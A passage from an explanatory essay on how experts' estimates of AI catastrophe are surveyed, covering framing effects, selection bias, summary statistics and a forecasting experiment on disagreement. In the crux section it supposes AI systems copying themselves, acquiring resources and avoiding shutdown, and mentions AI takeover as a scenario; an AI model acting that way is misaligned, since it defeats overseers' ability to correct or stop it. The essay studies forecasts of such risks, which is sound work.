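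Calculating the panel's overall risk requires the probability of each scenario, which the institute's first survey doesn't provide. The institute originally reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the experts had actually predicted what percentage of panel members would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of the world. Someone who is certain of rapid progress but expects a third of the panel to deny it should answer 67%. The institute later corrected its wording, as an update to Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records. Without scenario probabilities, we can only say that the panel's overall estimate probably lies between its slow and rapid figures.

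### Fifty-nine people at a summit

The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only meeting for leaders in the effort to prevent existential catastrophes. Its organisers surveyed attendees before the 2026 event, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was higher, at 34%, because nine people answered 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI Impacts' respondents in 2023.

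The question didn't mention AI, so the 25% covers every cause. One respondent said most of their probability came from the knock-on effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also interpreted disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad.

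The attendees also expected powerful AI much sooner than the institute's panel did. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, was 2033. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this around 2050 if it happened at all. The panel's definition was easier to meet in that it left out physical work, but it also required AI to outperform a top-10% professional in every desk-based occupation, which made it harder. These differences in definition probably don't fully explain the 17-year gap.

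Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was −0.25, so differences in timelines explain only about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

When the organisers published the results online, a critic objected that they had invited people partly because they already agreed with a cluster within AI safety close to effective altruism. The critic said the organisers had then given them memos by prominent members of that cluster, polled them and presented the results as what leaders and key thinkers believed. The critic guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk tends to draw people who are worried about it, and had warned of this when they published the results. They replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos became prominent,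 and that many people had probably answered before reading them.

The selection probably narrowed the range of answers at both ends. Another commenter noted that people who expect AGI to be far off are less likely to work in AI safety, and that those who worry mainly about present-day harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. But commenters also thought some more alarmed groups, such as campaigners for a pause in AI development, were poorly represented. The true median for everyone who has thought hard about the problem could be well below 25%, but the summit can't show how far.

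### Two older surveys

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey of researchers with papers at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and people who had answered Grace's 2016 survey. Among the 373 who answered the question about long-run effects, the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was only 2%, compared with 20% for an "extremely good" one. Yet 68% of the survey's respondents wanted society to give AI safety more priority (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The team described AI safety broadly, in terms of making systems robust and trustworthy, so a respondent could support it without fearing extinction.

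*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed computational linguists, who study how computers process language, in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. It found that 36% agreed it was "plausible" that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A respondent who put the chance at 2% could reasonably have called it plausible, so the 36% isn't an estimate of how likely such a catastrophe is. Some respondents complained that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder version. The 327 answers came from about 5% of the researchers the team wanted to reach.

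| Group | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning authors, 2019 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect of human-level AI | None | 2% |
| Machine-learning authors, 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect of human-level AI | None | 5% |
| Computational linguists, 2022 | AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is "plausible" | This century | None (36% agreed) |
| Expert panel, 2026, assuming slow progress | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% |
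| Expert panel, 2026, assuming rapid progress | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 10% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| MIT's AI risk experts | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or similar harm | 2030 | None (mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks) |

The two machine-learning rows are fairly comparable, and so are the two expert-panel rows, but ranking the other groups by their numbers would be a mistake. For example, the summit's 25% includes a loss of control in which nobody dies, an outcome the expert panel's question excluded.

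### How selection works

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 machine-learning researchers are seriously worried about catastrophe and 800 are not. One in five of the worried researchers moves into AI safety, but only one in a hundred of the others does. Without anyone changing their mind or learning anything, the safety field then has 40 worried members and 8 unworried ones. This means 83% of its members are worried, compared with 20% of the original group.

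Sceptics have little reason to spend a career studying a danger they consider imaginary, so a search for experts on AI catastrophe will find few sceptics. This selection need not explain all of the safety specialists' worry, because they also learn about the risk through their work.

Networks can add to the imbalance. People tend to recommend colleagues who share their interests, so a panel that grows through referrals may become more uniform, as may a guest list drawn up by people who know one another. The channel used to reach people also matters. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, about 37% of respondents had heard about it through Twitter. Of all respondents, 58% were from the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, and 8% were from Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26% of members.

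Researchers' networks can also mislead them about what their colleagues think, since the loudest views around them may shape their impression of expert opinion. Michael's team asked respondents to guess how many of their peers believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field. The average guess was 47%, but only 17% believed it.

Company insiders' salaries, shares and loyalties may bias their answers. Critics suspect them of hype, but the same interests could lead them to play down a product's dangers. There is some evidence that opinions vary by employer. In the computational linguistics survey, 82% of academics agreed that private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of respondents in industry. The gap could also arise because industry staff know their employers better, or because people who dislike the firms' influence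 avoid working for them.

AI Impacts can't be sure whether its median rose in 2024 because researchers became more worried or because different researchers replied. The institute can rule out the second explanation for its panel because it questions the same people repeatedly. When 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question about AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But the institute still can't tell from this whether the panel was typical of its professions.

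### Experts on what?

Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that influence AI. These factors greatly affect the probability of catastrophe. For AI to kill a tenth of humanity, someone would have to build a sufficiently capable system, companies or armed forces would have to misuse it or lose control of it, and governments would have to fail to stop the disaster in time. Machine-learning researchers have an obvious advantage only in judging the first of these.

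Some of the institute's forecasters, for instance, made a prediction about politics, expecting smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules before the death toll reached 10%. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as such a restriction because both were already public.

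AI researchers' opinions on political questions can depend on where they studied. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers gave the risks from US–China competition over AI an average of 1.8, the lowest of 13 issues, while the American public gave them 2.5. Researchers who had studied in China as undergraduates gave 2.3, and those who had studied in Europe gave 1.6. Zhang and colleagues thought the wording might have contributed to the low score, since researchers could believe the danger was real but doubt that careful management would reduce it. By contrast, MIT's experts, who included policymakers and risk managers, put competitive dynamics among the five most severe AI risks.

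Safety specialists also seem to think much of the problem is political. When asked which fields most needed significantly more resources, the summit attendees chose advocacy and policy most often. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options.

Including several professions on a panel is a sensible response, but it may not add points of view. In the institute's first three surveys, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. The professions may agree because they have read the same evidence. Economists willing to make forecasts about AI every month may also have more in common with the panel's computer scientists than with most economists.

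## How much does the answer depend on how the question is put?

Economists and computer scientists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave similar forecasts, but a single group can give very different ones when the question is put differently. In 2022, a group of college graduates put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 at 2%. When the institute asked them again in another way, they put it at 1 in 30 million.

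### Percentages or "1 in X"

The institute surveyed these 912 graduates, who according to Williams came largely from the UK and the US, alongside its forecasting tournament. It first asked for percentages, and the graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the experts (6% and 3%). In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said he had at first wondered whether the team had learned anything from the superforecasters and experts that it couldn't have got from random people online.

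The institute then asked the same people again, giving them about ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time the graduates had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

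The first AI figure, a 2% chance of extinction, is 600,000 times the second, a 1-in-30-million chance. With 8 billion people alive, the first amounts to 160 million expected deaths and the second to about 270. The two beliefs are incompatible, so at least one set of answers doesn't describe what the graduates thought.

Karger suspects that many people who give a low percentage don't really distinguish 2% from 1 in 300,000. As an example, Karger recalls a New York Times podcast host asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic, then put the chance at about 15%.

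The "1 in X" answers may be no better. When the institute removed the rarest events from its list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that the risk is very small, in which case "1 in 30 million" means little more than "the smallest number on the list". Readers may also mistake a 1-in-700 chance for a bigger risk than a 1-in-500 chance, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), so some graduates who were worried about AI could have written a large X by mistake.

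The institute also changed the examples and the answer format at the same time, and it asked people to answer a second time, which may have hinted that their first answers were wrong. Other experiments suggest that the format matters by itself. When psychologists asked about rare hazards, people gave very different estimates on a "1 in x" scale than on an "x in 100,000" scale, even when they were shown comparison risks. A better version of the institute's experiment would separate the effects of format and examples by using four groups. Two would answer in percentages and two in odds, and in each pair one group would see rare events and the other everyday ones, such as the roll of a die.

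### Do researchers who answer 5% mean something smaller?

AI Impacts asks researchers for percentages, so its 5% median could also be an artefact of that format. Grace doubts this, arguing in AI Impacts' FAQ that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. If 5% meant a fraction of 1%, it is also unclear what the many answers of 10% and 50% would mean. Grace adds that the effect has been found only once, that nobody knows whether the lower answers are more reliable, and that people who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human AI give similar or slightly higher probabilities. If exposure to other rare events made people lower their estimates, those people should have lowered theirs already.

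Critics reply that the problem is anchoring, not rounding. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen or has in mind, and Yudkowsky (2008) discusses how such biases distort judgments of global risks. Most of the percentages we meet in daily life lie between 1 and 99, so a researcher who thinks extinction is "extremely unlikely but not impossible" might choose 5% because it feels extremely low on that scale. Asked for odds, the same researcher would write something like 1 in a million, because people usually see odds applied to lotteries and lightning, where 1 in 20 sounds alarmingly high.

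This reply answers Grace's point about rounding, because it explains how someone gets to 5% without rounding. Khan's 15% suggests that some people could have reached 10% in the same way. The argument that relies on the views of people who have thought a lot about AI is also fairly weak, since people who find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

Anchoring can't easily explain the high answers. In the 2024 survey, 26% of researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 25% or more, and it's hard to believe that many of them meant "extremely unlikely". Anchoring could affect the median much more. In 2023, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so if about one in seven of them meant a much smaller chance, the true median would be below 5%.

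Grace and colleagues think their respondents' quantitative training may protect them from such large shifts, which seems likely. Still, an effect a thousand times weaker than the one in the graduates would lower a 5% estimate to less than 0.01%. Repeating the experiment on experts would test how much their answers shift, but the institute had not done so by September 2024.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

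Wording also affects forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. In the 2023 survey, some respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for human-level AI to become that likely. Others saw three horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability of human-level AI by each. The first group put an even chance 17 years away, while the second put it 34 years away. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

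Grace and colleagues don't explain the difference. One likely cause is that the first form requires respondents to say when the chance will reach 90%, which more or less implies that it will. The second form lets a sceptic give a low probability for every time horizon.

The researchers pool both halves by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how the chance rises from 0 towards 100% over time, and then averaging the curves. The average curve crosses 50% after 24 years, in 2047. Using only one form of the question would have given a date around 2040 or 2057, depending on the form.

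The gap between answers to the two forms of the question is larger than the widely reported change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the pooled date moved from 2060 to 2047. That change is still probably real, because both surveys used both forms. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the pooled 37 years of 2022. Trends between surveys with identical questions are more reliable than the dates themselves.

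Forecasters who estimate the risk of catastrophe "by 2100" are also given a date and asked for a probability. If the pattern carries over, asking them for the year in which the risk will reach 5% would produce more alarming results.

### Tasks or occupations

The largest gap in the 2023 timelines is between forecasts for two descriptions of what looks like the same achievement. The pooled forecast was an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which covers every task, by 2047, and an even chance of "full automation of labour", which covers every occupation, by 2116.

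An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The forecast dates for the two should therefore be close together, but they were more than sixty years apart in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. A third method supported the earlier date. The team asked researchers what fraction of the way to human level their own area had come during their careers. Extrapolating from the answers put the median area 19 years from human level.

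Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but the two questions did differ in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably name a later date than someone who has thought about "every task" only in general. If so, the later answer may be more carefully considered, or it might equally come from fixating on one difficult example.

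*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys but still gives 2047 as the 2023 survey's key finding on timelines. A reader who saw only 2116 would get a very different idea of what AI researchers expect.

### When the part is likelier than the whole

The chance of a car crash caused by ice can't exceed the chance of a car crash. In the same way, the chance that AI causes extinction because people fail to control it can't exceed the chance that AI causes extinction at all. AI Impacts' respondents appear to have broken this rule. These are the 2023 results for the three versions of the question about extinction or similar disempowerment:

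| What causes the outcome | People asked | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Adding a 100-year deadline to the question lowered the share of high answers, as it should. Restricting the question to loss of control also narrowed it, but the answers were higher.

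Each respondent saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves, and the difference between the versions is smaller than the medians suggest. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 47% and 51% about one time in ten. The medians look further apart because they jump from one round number to the next, as in the rise between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. However, the same two versions also had medians of 5% and 10% in 2022, so chance is a less convincing explanation.

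Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer event that includes it, because the details make it easier to imagine. The phrase "inability to control" suggests how a disaster might happen, which "future AI advances" does not.

The incoherence matters because AI Impacts relies on the rule that respondents broke, which is that a broad risk must be at least as likely as any narrower risk it includes. It reasons that if some people say the risk is at least 5% ever, others at least 5% within a hundred years, and others at least 5% from loss of control, then the group as a whole must think the risk from all causes, at any time, is at least 5%. By the same reasoning, the 10% for loss of control would show that the group puts the total risk at 10% or more, but the people who answered the broad question gave a median of 5%.

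The answer to a narrow question is a reliable minimum for the broad one only if people answer coherently. If a vivid scenario pushes answers up, the narrow figure may be too high to serve as that minimum. AI Impacts can still truthfully report that the median was at least 5% on every wording, since the broad question produced 5%, but it can't use the other wordings to argue that the group's real estimate must be higher.

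Some changes of wording make no difference. When the team asked how much priority society should give AI safety research, it showed half of the 2023 respondents an extra example, about bias in AI systems. Their answers matched those of the other half.

### What the answer sheet suggests

The options on a questionnaire can suggest to respondents what a normal answer is. One questionnaire on existential catastrophe from AI offered a menu of 33 probabilities from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%, and respondents had to scroll past the low ones to find the high ones. Another researcher, whose own survey had asked for a number without offering options, objected that such fine gradations at the bottom made low answers seem more natural. That's plausible, but evenly spaced options from 0 to 100% would also bias the answers, because someone who believes the risk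 is one in a million would have no suitable option. Without randomly assigning respondents to different menus, nobody can tell how much this one affected the answers.

AI Impacts' five-outcome question has a different problem, because the answers must add up to 100%. Anyone who thinks the worst outcome has a one-in-a-million chance must enter 0.0001% there and make the other four add up to 99.9999%. Most people will round to 0% or 1% instead. High answers are awkward too, since every point given to disaster must be taken from the other outcomes. This may partly explain why the mean for an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, while the mean for the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%. An extremely bad outcome would seem to include extinction, so its probability should be at least as high. But the two questions don't match exactly, because the five-outcome question concerned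 only the effects of human-level AI.

A nearly blank scale can also distort answers. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a medical project in which experts on oesophageal cancer marked probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. The experts felt uncomfortable with so few labels, and when they had to put several marks on one line, they tended to space them to look nice.

### Turning many answers into one number

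Even if every respondent answered perfectly, the result would still depend on how the answers were summarised. Suppose five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 17.2%.

Statisticians sometimes use the geometric mean of odds instead. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The method is to convert each probability to odds, multiply them together, take the fifth root (because there are five experts) and convert the result back:

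- The five odds are roughly 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5.
- Their product is about 0.0000002, and its fifth root is about 0.0457.
- As a probability, that is 0.0457 ÷ 1.0457, or about 4.4%.

Journalists could also report that 40% of these experts see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. All four summaries are correct, but they respond to different things, which becomes clear if one expert at a time changes their mind:

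| Change | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 17.2% | 4.4% | 40% |
| The 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 5% | 17.2% | 1.1% | 40% |
| The 5% becomes 10% | 10% | 18.2% | 5.0% | 60% |
| The 60% becomes 99% | 5% | 25.0% | 9.6% | 40% |

The median describes a typical respondent well, but it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are. The mean depends heavily on their answers. In the original example, the expert who said 60% contributes 12 of the mean's 17.2 percentage points. There is still a good argument for using the mean, because if you think one of the five experts is right and have no idea which, your own probability should be 17.2%.

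The geometric mean of odds gives a tenfold difference in odds the same weight wherever it occurs, so an answer of one in a million has much more influence than it does in the mean. It also has the convenient property that if all five experts double their odds in response to the same new evidence, the group's odds double too. Its weakness is that a single answer of 0% makes the result 0%.

How much the "1 in X" problem matters also depends on the summary statistic. Grace suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers in the AI Impacts surveys stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but points out that this doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean. That's right, as the second row of the table shows, but the same change cuts the geometric mean of odds to a quarter of its original value. The median changes only if anchoring affects people who answered 5% or more.

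Headlines about researchers' estimates mostly use the median or the share above a round number. Grace calls the 5% median the surveys' headline result, while the abstract of the 2023 paper reports the share of respondents who gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. The share is easy to understand, but it counts answers of 10% and 90% the same and jumps when a few people move from 9% to 10%.

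### Asking better questions

Survey researchers can't check which wording gives the most accurate probability of extinction, but they can test their methods on rare events with known frequencies. Karger tried this on Rodriguez during their interview, asking for the chance that a person in the US would die of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed the guess to 1 in 70,000 after learning that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. The comparison made the estimate higher and more accurate, so examples of rare events don't always lower people's answers.

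One guess proves very little. In 2024 the institute was running a larger, similar experiment. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking about rare events produce more accurate forecasts, though Karger warned that this might not hold up. Bee stings, which kill people every year, are also very different from extinction by AI, which has no track record. Karger hopes to move from one to the other in stages, for example by asking how likely lightning will be to kill a random person in fifty years' time, when past frequencies will be a less reliable guide.

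Morris, writing with the institute, also notes that people tend to ignore very unlikely events in ordinary life but overestimate them when asked about them, so asking the question may itself inflate the answer. The institute has considered asking for comparisons instead, such as whether the risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. Most people find it easier to say which of two risks is larger than to estimate a number.

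Asking for a range of possibilities may help too. *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 732 people, in which anchoring had less effect when people described how likely various values were than when they gave a single best guess. Those who saw an anchor first also gave narrower distributions than those who saw none, so an anchor can make people seem surer than they otherwise would. The technique suits quantities such as a death toll or an arrival date better than yes-or-no events such as extinction.

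Paying people for accurate forecasts can make them try harder, but payment for a forecast about 2100 would come too late to motivate anyone. The institute instead pays people for predicting what a group of accurate forecasters will say. In an experiment with 1,500 members of the public on short-range questions, people paid this way did about as well as those paid for being right, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. The method depends on a good reference group, since paying for predictions of randomly chosen people's views would reward guessing what is popular.

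Asking people to choose between bets has worked less well. The researcher offers a choice between a prize if the event happens and a lottery with known odds, then adjusts the odds until the person finds both equally attractive. The cancer experts found many of the lotteries hard to imagine because they involved rare or unethical situations. The method also took far too long for the thousands of probabilities the project needed.

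Other precautions take little effort. AI Impacts asks test respondents to think aloud as they fill in its questionnaire, which shows whether they understand the questions as intended. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises giving a risk in more than one format. A survey could do this by telling a respondent who types 5% that this means 1 in 20 and letting them revise the answer. Researchers can also publish individual answers alongside the summary, as AI Impacts does with its anonymised data, so that a reader who prefers the mean or the geometric mean of odds can calculate it.

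## Why do informed people still disagree after arguing it out?

Better survey questions can measure people's beliefs more precisely, but they can't explain why those beliefs differ so much. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tried to find out why by having people with opposing views argue at length. Its 2022 tournament rewarded participants for persuading one another, and a smaller experiment in 2023 asked 22 people to work out together what would change their minds. Very few participants changed their minds.

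### Rewards for persuasion

According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the tournament, which ran in four stages between June and October 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a report that draws on the tournament's forecasts, describes the method. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members argued and forecast again. The groups debated 59 questions. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, so people had a reason to explain their views clearly.

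Debate made little difference. The AI experts' final median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For a global catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear and biological threats, but the gap was much wider for AI.

The two groups often agreed about AI's near future. For example, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that both groups had underestimated AI progress and that their near-term forecasts were about equally accurate, so these results don't favour either group.

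Some readers blamed the tournament's design for the lack of persuasion. The blog post *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant recalled that team discussion tailed off. Another had spent so long among people worried about AI that they were unprepared to argue with intelligent people who thought it was mostly hype. If these complaints were right, a longer and more focused debate between better-prepared people should have brought the groups closer.

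### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents show that they can describe each other's views fairly, then agree in advance on what evidence should change either side's mind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

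The organisers picked 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The organisers also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom they expected to give more than 10%. This group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

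Sceptics read essays making the case for concern, and most attended question sessions with specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where each tried to summarise the other's position. Between calls, they debated on an online forum.

The participants were arguing about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the usual one, because a future in which billions of people live on under AI control might not qualify.

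| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after | Who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% | 5 raised it, 4 lowered it, 1 corrected a typo |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% | 6 lowered it, none raised it |

Little of even this small convergence came from argument. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only weeks before the project began. A fourth had come to think an AI takeover was more likely relative to extinction, and the question didn't count a takeover alone. Only one cited a better understanding of a relevant fact, the rate at which other species died out after humans appeared. The sixth gave no reason. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

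When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% in the sceptical group, so the disagreement was not about whether a few people might survive on remote islands.

The organisers chose people for their strong disagreement, so the experiment can't show how an undecided researcher would respond to the same eight weeks. Time and good arguments did not resolve the disagreement among these 22 people, and Rosenberg and colleagues tested four possible explanations.

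### Did they understand each other?

The evidence is mostly against the simplest explanation, which is lack of engagement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics doubted long chains of theory and thought killing everyone would be very hard. Sceptics knew that the concerned group saw controlling advanced AI as an unsolved technical problem and feared that competition would make developers careless.

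The lists differed in one important way, though. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that the concerned group's first argument was that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics left this out when they summarised the concerned case. The sceptics understood the particular dangers, but may have missed how the concerned group combined them into one argument.

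Summarising an argument is also a modest test of understanding, since a person can state it correctly without taking it seriously. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that deeper understanding might take longer. They call their evidence against this explanation "moderate" in the report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion, and "moderate" seems fairer because the evidence comes from 22 people.

### What could change their minds by 2030?

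The two sides might instead disagree about what will happen in the next few years. If so, they should be able to name events that would settle the dispute. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute. They turned the best of these into forecasting questions, almost all of which would be answered by 2030.

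To score a crux, the organisers needed to know how likely a person thought the event was, and what risk of catastrophe they would give if it happened. From these and the person's current forecast, they could work out what risk the person should give if the event didn't happen, because the two forecasts, weighted by how likely the person thinks each outcome is, must average to the current one.

Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. She must then lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't:

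0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

The "value of information" of a crux measures how far a person expects their forecast to move once they know the answer. If P is the forecast today, c the chance of the event, and P₁ and P₀ the forecasts with and without it, then:

value of information = c × D(P₁, P) + (1 − c) × D(P₀, P)

where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D measures the distance between two probabilities. Because it uses logarithms, a move from 0.1% to 0.2%, which doubles the risk, counts about a hundred times as much as a move from 15% to 15.1%. Alice's crux scores about 0.0045, using base-10 logarithms. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score about 0.217, the maximum for her. Her crux therefore scores about 2% of the maximum, which was fairly good by the project's standards. Among the project's questions, the median concerned participant's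 best crux scored about 5% of the maximum, and the median sceptic's about 10%.

A crux can be informative for each person without bringing them closer together, so the organisers also calculated how much each question would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best one asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can do three things: plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being deactivated outside the laboratory. It was the most unifying question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs. Here is how it would affect one typical pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael:

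| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the organisers combined into about 22.2%. The gap between Blake and Yael would be 30.3 points with the finding and 19.2 without it, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. That is one point smaller than today's gap, a reduction of a little under 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues report 5.35% because they measure disagreement with logarithms.

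Yael and Blake would come closer only if evaluators did not find these abilities, because years of progress without them appearing would somewhat reassure Yael. If evaluators did find them, Yael would worry much more and Blake hardly any more, so they would end up further apart.

Other sceptics would respond more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic also saw only a 1% chance of such a finding. Anyone who starts at 0.1% has to expect small changes. They can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of one day believing the risk is 1%, because their average future forecast would then be higher than 0.1%.

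A near-term crux could in principle close almost the whole gap. Suppose Alice thinks the risk is 1% and Bob 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They would differ only over how likely the growth was, and would agree once they knew whether it had happened. None of the project's cruxes came close to this. That is fairly good evidence that the groups' dispute is not mainly about the next few years, although better questions may exist. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes a companion project in which interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced another 75 candidate questions.

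Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. The concerned group gave a median chance of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the sceptical group gave 2%. The organisers also asked how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 participants said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four saw no effect. Some thought such growth would prove that AI was controllable, while others thought it would prove that AI was dangerously powerful.

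These conditional forecasts are also fragile. One question was about two AI-caused disasters, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said such disasters would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. When the group spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their original forecast. The exact figure of 5% is therefore not very reliable, but the gap is so large that a crux several times better would still leave most of it.

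### What has happened since

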